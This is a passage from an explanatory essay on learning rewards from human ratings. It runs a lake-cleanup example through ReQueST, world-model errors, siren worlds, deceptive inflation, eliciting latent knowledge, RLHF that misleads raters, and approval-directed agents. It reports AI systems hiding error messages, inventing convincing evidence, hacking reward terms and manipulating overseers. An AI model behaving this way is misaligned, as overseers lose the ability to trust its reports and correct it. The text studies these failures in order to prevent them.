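| Novelty, Jₙ | Average distance from the trajectories already labelled | Cover a wide range of behaviour |

A search on any of these alone could produce nonsense that no user could label. ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J is one of the four criteria and λ sets how much plausibility counts. With λ at 0, the search may invent states that could never follow one another. With a very high λ, it stays close to what the world model predicts and may miss the odd cases that would teach the reward model most.

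The user labels each step of the synthesised trajectories, and ReQueST retrains all four networks on the enlarged set of labels. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied with what the reward model has learned. The agent then plans by model predictive control. It searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total predicted reward, carries out the first part, and plans again from wherever it ends up.

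Reddy and colleagues tested this in three domains, with programs that gave correct labels in place of human users:

- In recognising handwritten digits, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4.
- In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test.
- In a car-racing video game, the agent saw only images and had to stay on the road.

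ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of methods that collected labels only on behaviour carried out in the training environment. In the navigation task, its reward model recognised all the unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. The other methods learned about none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

ReQueST did no better than the other methods when the navigation agent started in the same place in training and test, or when the digit task used the same digits in both. Its advantage came from asking about situations missing from the real data. In the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues wrote the world model by hand instead of learning it, so there was probably little forecast error to exploit. The best λ in that task was 0, because the aim was to ask about places the agent had never been.

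Car racing was the harder test of the forecasts because it used a learned world model like Ha and Schmidhuber's. The synthesised trajectories were incomprehensible even at high values of λ, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each one from a real recorded state. Results were best when the world model determined every later state. The most useful criterion also varied by task: leaving out uncertainty hurt performance on digits and navigation, while leaving out low reward hurt most in car racing, where unsafe states were rare in the data.

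### Why it helps to show people the highest-scoring behaviour

The high-reward criterion repairs the reward model using the same search that causes Goodhart effects. ReQueST runs that search before deployment and shows the results to the user, who can correct the scores before anyone acts on them.

This happened in the navigation task. The first demonstrations ran up and to the right from neutral ground to the goal, so the reward model predicted even higher reward further in that direction. The first high-reward queries landed in the far corner, well past the goal. The simulated user labelled them neutral, and later queries moved back to the goal. In the lake example, a reward model might learn that shorter projects are better and give its highest score to a plan that finishes in a day. The residents would see that forecast early and rate it badly.

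But the user's labels correct only the reward model's errors in predicting those labels. If the forecast shows a box teleporting into a robot's hand, the user will reasonably label the result good, and the reward model will learn to favour it. The likelihood term may not help, because it comes from the same world model, which can wrongly assign that trajectory a high likelihood. The labels also cannot correct the user's own mistakes, such as overrating clear water. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that users may be unable to judge complex long-term decisions, such as how to manage a public transport system.

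The search before deployment also has to be about as thorough as the one after it, or the planner may find mistakes that nobody has seen.

The remedy for forecast error is to carry out the highest-rated plans and correct the world model with the results, as Amigo and colleagues did with their robot. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to AI research, where a language model predicts how proposed experiments will turn out. Its predictions improve when its records include the real outcomes of a few top-rated proposals. This works well when a failed trial means only a lost hour of computing or a dropped box, but a town can't try seven rounds of bad plans on its only lake.

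### A three-dimensional test with human raters

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the ReQueST experiment with human feedback and a harder task. The agent sees a three-dimensional arena in the first person and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the agent can fall off the edge of the arena. In another, it must not touch two red blocks, because the distance between them determines the reward that an ordinary learning agent receives. Each version came in three sizes, and the smaller arenas were harder.

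Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arenas while trying to avoid the dangers. The world model was trained on their 15,000 recordings. One contractor then spent 10 hours watching imagined video clips and drawing a curve under each with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The first 500 clips showed random behaviour, and the next 200 showed behaviour that the reward model scored as very good or very bad.

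At test time, the agent imagined 128 random sequences of 100 actions, chose the one with the highest predicted reward, carried out its first 50 actions and planned again. This is best-of-n with n = 128, repeated up to 18 times in a full episode.

In the version with the edge, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for random actions. A standard reinforcement-learning agent ate all three, but fell more than 900 times while learning to avoid the edge. Overall, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, and all of those during training were mistakes by the contractors. In the version with the blocks, only ReQueST could do the task. The standard agent learned to push the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high value, and barely performed the task.

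Blurry forecasts caused most of the failures. Apples flickered in and out of the imagined videos, and long sequences sometimes became a jumble of colours. This confused the agent and made the contractor's ratings less consistent. The instructions told contractors to give a neutral score of 0 when a video was too blurry to follow. This rule is sensible for apples, since it gives no credit for an outcome that nobody can make out. It is less safe near the edge, where a blurred fall would get 0 instead of the lowest possible score.

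The agent also hacked a part of the reward that Rahtz and colleagues had written by hand. They had added a bonus for when the predicted reward is high and then suddenly drops, as it does when the agent eats an apple and the apple disappears. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away so that the apple left its view, and then turned back to do it again.

The forecasts were too poor to check the finished agent in imagination, so Rahtz and colleagues had to choose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena. They say this would not be possible in a real-world application.

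### How good forecasts are in 2026

World models have improved a great deal since then, but accurately predicting what an action will change is still difficult. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 AI models on 1,632 tasks. In each task, the model read the history of an interaction with a system, such as a database or a game, and predicted the system's response to the next action. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, was right 49.6% of the time, and the second best 28.1%.

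The average across all models was 43.5% when the action changed nothing, but only 5.1% when it changed things not named in it. Missing such changes would matter for the lake, where a plan to clear the water also affects the fish. However, nearly all of the tasks with unnamed changes also depended on an event more than 40 turns earlier, so the long histories may account for part of the gap.

*How To Train Your World Model* (Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how such errors affect decisions. Its set-up closely resembles the one with the residents, except that a language model does the rating. An agent proposes five actions, a world model predicts the result of each, the agent's own language model rates the predictions from 1 to 10, and the agent takes the action with the highest rating. The table shows the results for Gemma-4-31B, the largest model tested. A score of 1 is what the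 agent achieves with an exact simulator.

| Environment | No forecasts | Forecasts without special training | Forecasts after training on recorded experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Text-based quests | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Online shopping | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Word game with a hidden impostor | 0.78 | −0.05 | 0.73 |
| Negotiation | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

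Forecasts made without special training worsened the agent's performance in four of the five environments, while forecasts made with it improved performance in four. With the other three language models, even forecasts made without training helped in 13 of 15 cases. Those models often did badly without forecasts, so a wrong forecast could do less harm.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports that, in a small simulated environment, an agent that planned with a language model's forecasts scored 0.0, while random actions scored 3.8. Planning with a program that reproduced the environment exactly scored 7.5. Some of the language model's replies were unreadable and were counted as predicting no change, so wrong predictions may not explain the whole failure.

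Even perfect forecasts do not guarantee better decisions. In the interactive tasks of *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. Most models still did slightly worse on average when they could use it, with the GPT-5 family as the exception. Some agents rarely consulted the simulator, and others misread the results or failed to act on them. The study's models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use simulators better.

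Success at a task is also weak evidence that an agent predicts well. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained a small language model to predict what would happen next in household tasks. Its success rate at the tasks rose from 11.5% to 37.3%. When they repeated the training with wrong outcomes, taken from other moments in the recordings, its predictions were only 27% accurate, compared with 57% after correct training, but it still succeeded in 34.6% of attempts. Much of the improvement seems to have come from other effects of training, such as considering more alternatives and getting stuck in loops less often.

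A more direct check is to measure what share of the runs that succeed in the world model also succeed in reality. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, reports that this share stays high in structured environments but drops in open-ended ones unless designers add techniques that anchor the predictions. Cleaning a lake is closer to an open-ended environment.

### Penalties for uncertain forecasts

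If a planner is likely to exploit a model where data are scarce, one defence is to make it avoid forecasts that the model is unsure about. A common way to estimate this uncertainty is to train an ensemble, which is a group of world models that differ in their random starting points or training data. They tend to agree where there are plenty of records and to disagree where they have to extrapolate. The planner can then use

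penalised rating = average rating − κ × standard deviation of the ratings,

where κ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose five world models each make a forecast for two of the lake plans. The residents rate the five forecasts for dredging 6, 6, 7, 6 and 5, and those for 200 tonnes of enzyme 10, 10, 10, 2 and 8. The enzyme has the higher average rating, 8 against 6. With κ at 1, the penalised ratings are 4.9 for the enzyme and 5.4 for dredging, so the town chooses dredging.

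Other methods are stricter. Robust planning, as described in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, assumes the worst case among a set of plausible models, which for the enzyme would mean a rating of 2. MOReL, a method from 2020, treats steps with very uncertain results as dead ends, and has strong guarantees on how far its policy can fall short of the best one. A simpler defence, which the survey *World Models* calls common, is to keep forecasts short so that errors have less time to build up. For the lake, short forecasts would miss the consequences that take years to appear.

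Penalising uncertainty can rule out a new treatment that might work better than anything the town has tried. Some learning methods instead send the agent towards uncertain regions to gather data. ReQueST's uncertainty criterion is similar, but it selects behaviour on which reward models disagree, and the agent only imagines that behaviour. It seems reasonable to seek out uncertainty when choosing what to ask people about, but to avoid it when choosing how to treat the lake.

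The bigger weakness is that a model's forecasts can be wrong even when they show little uncertainty. Amigo and colleagues compared their large world model with a smaller one by sampling eight forecasts for each of 64 recorded robot runs. The spread of the forecasts was about two-thirds of their error in the large model, but just over a quarter in the smaller one. A penalty based on the smaller model's spread would therefore have badly understated the risk. Policies trained in the smaller model alone failed in all ten attempts to lift the real box.

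Comparing the predictions of an ensemble's members does not reveal errors that they all share. In the lake example, all five world models would have learned from the same monitoring stations, which sample only surface water. All five would correctly predict that the settling agent produces excellent readings, but those readings would not show its effect on deeper water.

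## Why a bad outcome can receive a good rating

Even with a perfect world model, the rating error, R − U, would remain, and it alone would lead the residents to choose the worse plan. In the invented scores used earlier, they would rate the settling agent 8 and dredging 7, although the true values are 3 and 8.

The town could add stations that sample the deep water, which would expose the settling agent. But according to a 2014 argument about "siren worlds", a strong enough search will find another bad outcome that also passes the new checks.

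### Outcomes built to deceive

The argument starts with a malicious AI system far more intelligent than people. Its designers have confined it so that it can only propose future worlds, each with a plan for bringing it about. People inspect the proposals, and the designers carry out the ones people approve. Two simplifying assumptions are that the system describes every world honestly and that the plans work perfectly. The system can then do harm only through its choice of which worlds to propose.

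People judge a world by inspection criteria, which include their values, the measurements they take, the summaries they ask for and the ways they follow up a suspicion. Even thorough criteria are much simpler than a whole world, so a huge number of worlds will satisfy them. The system can pick the worst of these, a siren world that looks irresistible but hides enormous suffering.

Closer inspection may make a bad plan more convincing, because the system can anticipate the inspection. A siren world might look odd at first, but each doubt would lead to an explanation that makes the world more attractive. In the lake example, a resident who worries about the fish could ask for the fish survey and find record numbers. The resident would then trust the plan more, even though the survey only counts fish and doesn't test them for toxins.

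### Deceptive outcomes without a deceiver

The malicious system is included only to make it plausible that siren worlds could exist. If they can, anyone who searches all possible worlds for the one they would rate highest may find one, even if nobody is trying to deceive them. The settling agent is a small example, since the planner did not intend to fool the residents.

Siren worlds may be much rarer than good ones, because a siren world has to contain both the bad things and whatever hides them, while a good world only has to be good. But the search can also select a marketing world, which gets the top rating because everything in it serves to impress the inspector. A marketing world need not hide anything terrible, but it has little room for anything that doesn't impress the inspector.

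Suppose two rulers each want to convince an outside observer that their people are happy. One rules free people who really are happy, and the other rules puppets that can act out any emotion and that the observer can't tell from people. The ruler with the puppets should score higher on whatever scale the observer uses, since the free people will spend some of their time on things that don't raise the score. Similarly, a marketing plan for the lake would spend the whole budget on clear water, landscaping and extra fish near the cameras. It would add no new poison, but it would leave no money to remove the poison already there.

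Adding more filters changes the criteria a plan has to meet. Suppose a computer program discards plans with suspicious chemistry, an engineer reads a summary of each remaining plan, and the residents watch the videos last. The search will now favour plans that pass the program, satisfy the engineer and please the residents, and the top-ranked plan may exploit whatever all three checks miss.

Extra checks still help, because they leave less for the search to exploit. How much they help depends on how many plans the search covers, and the argument gives no estimate of that. If engineers wrote the fifty plans for the lake, one toxin test on the fish might be enough. The same test would be a much weaker safeguard if the search covered every chemical that anyone could put in the water.

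### Is the highest-rated outcome worse than an average one?

Early critics agreed that the highest-rated world would probably not be the best one, but denied that this makes it bad. They argued that it could still have a fairly high true value, and that it still looks like the best choice because the rating is people's best estimate of what they want. One critic described a simple case in which, among all acceptable worlds, the rating is unrelated to the true value. The highest-rated world is then as good on average as a random acceptable one, so searching harder neither helps nor hurts.

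The critic is right about that case, which resembles the earlier case with independent errors. The siren-world argument depends on a further premise, that the most impressive outcomes tend to be worse than ordinary ones.

Some have suggested that looking good and being good compete for the same resources. Similarly, a world with as many bananas as possible probably has no apples, because banana plants take up all the land. This argument is plausible for a town with a fixed budget, but weaker if looking good takes few resources, since a plan could then both look good and be good.

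Another possible reason is that ordinary proposals come from people, who mostly suggest things that they or others would want. An engineer's plan for the lake reflects a lot of unstated judgement about what lakes are for. A search over everything physically possible lacks that judgement, so the plan it selects could easily be worse than an engineer's typical proposal. This reason seems stronger than the first because it doesn't depend on a tight budget.

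There was a similar dispute about whether to search less hard, for instance by accepting any outcome that people would consider good enough. Critics found it strange that asking for more should produce less, and one was horrified by the idea of pursuing the wrong goal less effectively as a safety measure. The earlier example, in which one plan in 1,000 was deceptive (rated 6 but worth −10), shows when each side is right. Suppose the town now picks at random among all plans rated above a threshold:

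| Threshold | Expected true value with no deceptive plans | Share of accepted plans that are deceptive | Expected true value with deceptive plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.2% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.3% | 1.18 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 5.6% | 1.10 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 30% | −1.45 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 83% | −7.9 |

If no plans are deceptive, the critics are right and a lower threshold only gives up value. If some are, a threshold of 4 or 5 is disastrous. A threshold of 2 is much better but still isn't safe, because about one in 80 of the plans it accepts is deceptive, compared with one in 1,000 of all plans.

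### Raters who see only part of the outcome

The siren-world argument is informal, and it covers both raters who can't see the whole outcome and raters who see all of it but fail to understand it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics for raters who see only part of the outcome. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system to get high scores from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of the system's behaviour.

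In their model, the rater sees an observation o, such as a log file or the residents' video and table. The rater then forms a belief about what really happened. B(s | o) is the probability that the rater gives to the outcome s after seeing o. The rating is the average value under this belief:

R = sum over all outcomes s of B(s | o) × U(s).

The rating can be too high or too low, and Lang and colleagues count the two kinds of error separately:

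- overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, R − U)
- underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, U − R)

It follows that R = U + E⁺ − E⁻, where each quantity is an average over what the policy leads to. The paper then defines two ways a policy can go wrong, both relative to the truly best policy.

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the policy has a higher rating than the best policy and also a larger overestimation error.
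- **Overjustification** means that the policy has a lower true value than the best policy and also a smaller underestimation error.

Lang and colleagues compare overjustification, the less familiar idea, to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The advisor gets a more accurate view of the work, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

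Their theorem is that if training on such ratings picks a policy that is not truly best, and the best policy does not get the top rating, the chosen policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The chosen policy has a higher rating R and a lower true value U than the best policy, so its R − U is larger. Since R − U equals the overestimation error E⁺ minus the underestimation error E⁻, the chosen policy must have a larger E⁺, a smaller E⁻ or both. A larger E⁺ together with the higher rating is deceptive inflation, and a smaller E⁻ together with the lower true value is overjustification.

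An inferior policy can look best only if the extra error in its favour is at least as large as its loss in true value. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) express this condition as an inequality in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*.

The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, so it is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how often training picks the wrong policy or how much harm that does. It also rests on several assumptions. What happened must completely determine what the rater sees. The reward model must learn from unlimited comparisons. The probability that the rater prefers one example to another must depend in a fixed way on the difference between the values the rater believes they have. Lang and colleagues call this model of the rater optimistic and expect problems at least as bad with real people. "Deceptive" does not imply intent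 here, since the definition refers only to ratings and errors.

The rater also doesn't know which policy produced the observation. If the rater knew the policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects, the errors would cancel out on average. For example, residents who knew that a plan used a settling agent, and understood what that does to toxins, could judge the outcome with little help from the video.

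### A trusting town and a suspicious one

Both failures can occur at the lake. Clear water with good surface readings could mean a clean lake, worth 9, or a lake with toxic mud, worth 3. If the residents believe with probability q that such a lake is clean, they will rate it 9q + 3(1 − q), or 3 + 6q. They rate the settling agent 8, so they are five-sixths sure the lake is clean. They rate dredging 7 instead of its true 8 because the video shows a building site and they aren't certain the crews removed everything.

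Another plan would dredge the lake and then drain it for a season, so that the video shows the clean lake bed. The town would lose a summer of fishing, which makes the plan worth 7.5, but the residents would have no doubt that the lake bed was clean, so they would rate the plan 7.5 too.

| Plan | True value | Rating by a trusting town (q = 5/6) | Rating by a suspicious town (q = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
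| Settling agent | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Dredging | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Dredging and draining | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The trusting town chooses the settling agent, which it overestimates by 5, and this is deceptive inflation. The suspicious town drains the lake, giving up half a point of true value to remove its own doubts, and this is overjustification. The choice switches at q = 0.75, and no value of q leads the town to choose plain dredging, the best plan. The formal definition of overjustification is broader than the name suggests. It also covers the settling agent, because the residents underestimate dredging by 1 and don't underestimate the settling agent at all.

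Suspicion does this town much less harm than trust does, but it can also lead to worse behaviour. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so a failed attempt leaves the same empty log as no attempt. A failed installation lowers the true reward by 5, and hiding the failure lowers it by a further r. Training favours hiding errors whenever a user who sees an empty log thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r). If r is 5, the threshold is 50%. In small simulations, the trained agents switched their behaviour exactly where the formula predicted.

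Above the threshold, the assistant stops hiding errors. But suppose the second of two packages will probably fail to install, so the assistant should stop after the first. A suspicious user takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure and gives it a low rating. Training then favours attempting the second installation and leaving any error visible.

Designers could try to correct for this if they knew what the raters believed. Lang and colleagues gave the training procedure a simulated user's exact beliefs. In three of four test cases, the procedure then found the best policy, which ordinary RLHF had failed to find, although they attribute one of the three successes to luck.

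Even if designers know exactly what people believe, they may not be able to infer people's values from their ratings. Suppose designers know that residents are five-sixths sure a clear lake is clean, and residents rate clear lakes at 8. This rating fits values of 9 for a clean lake and 3 for a toxic one, but it also fits 10 and −2, or even 7 and 13, which would make the toxic lake the better one. Collecting more ratings of the same kind of video and table can't settle which values are right, because the two lakes look identical in them. Showing residents simulated consequences before they rate, as in *RLHS* (2025), would help only if the simulation included a difference between the lakes, such as people falling ill.

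*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a partial safeguard, which is to train the reward model only on what the raters saw. A reward model that also reads the deep-water data, which the residents never saw, might learn that people like toxic mud, because the mud appears in outcomes they rated highly. The safeguard would prevent this kind of error, but it wouldn't lower the settling agent's rating.

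### Asking the system what it knows

The world model may contain information about the deep water even if the video and table don't show it. The residents could then ask the system whether the fish will be safe to eat, but it is difficult to get an honest answer about something they can't check. Christiano and colleagues named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge", with "latent" meaning hidden from the person who asks. They worried that training might produce a system that gives the answer people would believe instead of the one its world model supports.

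*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is certain to happen under some conditions and might happen under others. In the paper's model, an evaluator makes a best guess at the right answer, and the system earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches and 0 otherwise. An honest system gives the answer it considers most probable, while an "evaluation simulator" gives the answer the evaluator would consider true.

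The result depends on whether the evaluator's mistakes are learnable. They are learnable if, for some training question, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, given everything the system can observe. In that case, every "robustly capable" agent, one that does whatever earns the most reward in every situation considered, is an evaluation simulator. The reward depends only on matching the evaluator, so the agent gives the mistaken verdict when it can predict one. An earlier theorem implies that an agent this capable has an accurate picture of its environment, so its answer differs from what it believes.

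Human errors reward dishonesty in training only when the system can predict them. Suppose training covers 100 lakes, and the system has deep-water data that the residents lack. At 15 of the lakes, the water is clear but the fish are toxic, and the residents judge those fish safe. An honest system matches the residents' verdict at 85 lakes and an evaluation simulator matches it at all 100, so training favours the simulator. If the residents instead made their 15 mistakes at random, the system couldn't predict them, and no strategy would do better on average than honesty, which would again match 85 verdicts.

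A second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to label code as correct or incorrect. An engineer may label all the training programs accurately but would miss subtle bugs in harder ones. An honest system and an evaluation simulator then get equally high rewards in training and differ only on the harder programs. If the training method does not favor one capable agent over another that performs equally well, it may produce either one.

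The proofs need several assumptions:

- The system and the evaluator describe the world with the same variables, so that "safe to eat" means the same thing to both.
- The system is never wrong about what it directly observes.
- Each question asks for the value of one variable.
- For the theorem about learnable mistakes, the answer affects nothing except the reward, and the best way to answer depends on conditions in the environment.
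- The evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world, which Friedl and colleagues admit is too optimistic.

The assumption of full capability probably matters most in practice. A real system doesn't reach the maximum reward, and it might answer rare questions honestly if predicting people's errors is harder than reporting what it has worked out. The first theorem doesn't specify how capable a system must be before it stops answering these questions honestly. The second theorem is weaker still, because it shows only that dishonesty is possible. Neither theorem rules out methods that examine the system's internal workings as well as its answers, which Friedl and colleagues suggest researching.

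### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether training can exploit real people's mistakes. It compares how people judged answers from two language models, small by current standards, before and after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks and sampled 250 questions for each. In the first, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. In the second, the model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues paid the evaluators more for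 correct judgements and didn't tell them which version of the model they were judging.

The passage task used two reward models, a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers and a task-specific one trained on judgements of similar arguments. For programs, the reward came from passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

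| Task and reward | Increase in human approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers that people approved, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote a few more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. On the passages, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and the programs often passed them all.

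The results look less general after Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the reward models for the passage task were not given the passage, so these models could reward an argument only for sounding right. The language model usually received only the beginning of the passage during this training, which was not enough to determine the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. Training could therefore still teach it to be persuasive, but could hardly teach it to be correct.

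Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems, switched to a newer language model that they let reason before answering, and repeated the training with the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of reward hacking. When they kept the newer set-up but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward hacking didn't return. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the hacking seems to have depended on other details as well. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, retrain with the task-specific reward model or rerun the programming experiment. They did find that roughly a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

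These flaws make the original percentages a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. They matter less for the lake example, where the whole problem is missing information. A reward model that can't see the passage is like a resident whose table leaves out the deep water. Training against that reward model produced arguments that also fooled people who had the passage but only three minutes to check it.

### Persuading the people who rate

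*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on how far AI can move people's judgements when instructed to persuade. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted ratings by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems shifted ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI increased charity donations over a neutral chat by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

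The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

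People were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. This may be the most worrying result for a town that rates forecasts, because a long, detailed forecast could get a higher rating than a short one, whether or not its details are true.

The comparison is loose because these people were giving opinions on policy, which has no agreed right answer, and weren't trying to catch errors. A planner that produces forecasts also doesn't talk with the residents unless the town lets them question it.

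When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would be little help to the residents, because by then the town would already have treated the lake.

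## Approving actions instead of outcomes

The residents could read the engineering proposals for the lake and rate the proposed actions instead of the forecasts. In 2014, Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described an agent that works this way in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital. MONA, a training method from 2025, also relies on approval of actions.

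A goal-directed agent takes the action it expects to achieve its goal, such as a clean lake. For an approval-directed agent, the state of the lake matters only if it would affect the overseer's rating.

### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano calls the overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur. Arthur estimates what rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh doesn't normally see the actions, so most of these ratings stay hypothetical.

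Arthur chooses an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. A chess-playing Arthur would make the moves that Hugh thinks are good and pass over a brilliant one if Hugh couldn't see the point of it. At the lake, Arthur might work out that a certain bacterium would digest the toxins, but will do something else if Hugh would still doubt this after long thought.

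Hugh still benefits from having Arthur. As Christiano points out, Hugh can oversee many agents at once, since he rarely has to rate anything himself. The hypothetical Hugh can think for far longer than the real one has time for, with the help of assistants and powerful computers. He can also judge very small decisions. If he rates how a chess program explores possible moves, as well as the move it finally makes, billions of sensible small choices may add up to a program that plays much better than he does. Arthur can also help to choose or advise a better overseer for a more capable successor.

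These additions raise the limit on the quality of Arthur's decisions, but some of them also make Hugh's rating harder to predict, since nobody knows what Hugh would say after thinking for a century. Christiano worries that so much thinking could change Hugh's priorities or convince him that he is living in a simulation. Having Hugh think for a few hours at a desk under normal conditions seems much safer.

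The main safety claim is that such an agent fails gracefully. If Hugh felt apathetic and rated proposals superficially, Arthur would do careless work, and Hugh would soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the mistake, because Hugh might correct the goal if he found out. Arthur has no such reason unless Hugh would approve of hiding it. Christiano thinks that if Arthur turns out to be smarter than Hugh expected, the only problem is that some of Arthur's intelligence is wasted.

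This is reassuring about mistakes that people can notice and undo. It is less reassuring in the lake example, where a careless Hugh might approve the settling agent because the proposal reads well. The toxins would then end up in the fish even though Arthur wasn't plotting against anyone.

### How ratings should reflect risk

Hugh should generally give a higher rating to the action he expects to have better consequences. But Arthur doesn't know exactly what rating Hugh will give, and a careless choice of rating scale can make Arthur reckless.

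In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. If the bridge is sound, driving across is best, so Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for turning back. He crosses, although turning back from a sound bridge would have been only slightly worse than crossing it.

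Christiano recommends two fixes for this. One is to rate the decision by what Arthur knew when he made it. Crossing then gets a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe, so a lucky crossing gets a low one. The other is to make the ratings reflect how much is at stake. If a collapse gets 0 and a safe crossing gets 1, turning back from a sound bridge might get 0.999. Arthur would then expect a rating of about 0.999 for turning back and 0.99 for crossing, so he would turn back.

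When the stakes are high, Hugh should also sometimes insist that Arthur consult him, even if Arthur already knows the answer. Otherwise Arthur won't ask when he only thinks he knows.

### Learning approval from examples

If Arthur understands ordinary language, the designers could define approval as the rating Hugh would give an action after a few hours' thought. The problem is harder if Arthur can learn only from examples. In that case, he makes an observation at each step and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Hugh can rate any action at any step, including actions Arthur didn't take, and Arthur uses these ratings to improve his predictions.

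An obvious worry is that Arthur will manipulate the person who enters the ratings. Christiano argued that Arthur, unlike an agent that maximises reward, would make no effort to do so. A reader asked whether Arthur would show Hugh an argument so persuasive that anyone who read it would adopt alien values and approve of whatever Arthur did.

Suppose Arthur can either leave Hugh alone or hack him with the argument, and the ratings out of ten (the numbers are invented) would be these:

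| Who enters the rating | Rating for leaving Hugh alone | Rating for hacking Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is now | 8 | 1 |
| Hugh after the hack | 0 | 10 |

A reward maximiser takes into account that hacking Hugh changes his ratings. It would get an 8 from Hugh as he is and a 10 from the hacked Hugh, so it hacks him. Arthur instead estimates a single probability that Hugh will have been hacked by the time he enters his ratings, and uses it to evaluate both actions. With these numbers, Arthur hacks Hugh only if that probability is above 41%.

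The probability depends on what Arthur expects himself to do, so his expectation can be self-fulfilling, whether he expects to leave Hugh alone or is sure that he will hack him. Christiano agreed that this is only a weak protection. He put more trust in keeping actions too small to contain a whole attack, and in defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen. Outsiders who expect to take over the rating are also a danger, because they could influence Arthur in advance. Christiano wouldn't use this version where the stakes are high.

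In 2014 he also doubted that developers could get an approval-directed agent by searching through possible agents and testing their behaviour, because an agent that earns high approval in tests might not keep seeking approval outside them. He now thinks that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, could probably produce one.

### Why an action should be easier to judge than a future

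Judging how good a whole future is might require Hugh to assess billions of years of history and societies as alien to him as his own would be to the first farmers. In a follow-up essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that judging an action requires much less, since Hugh only has to know what the AI system knows.

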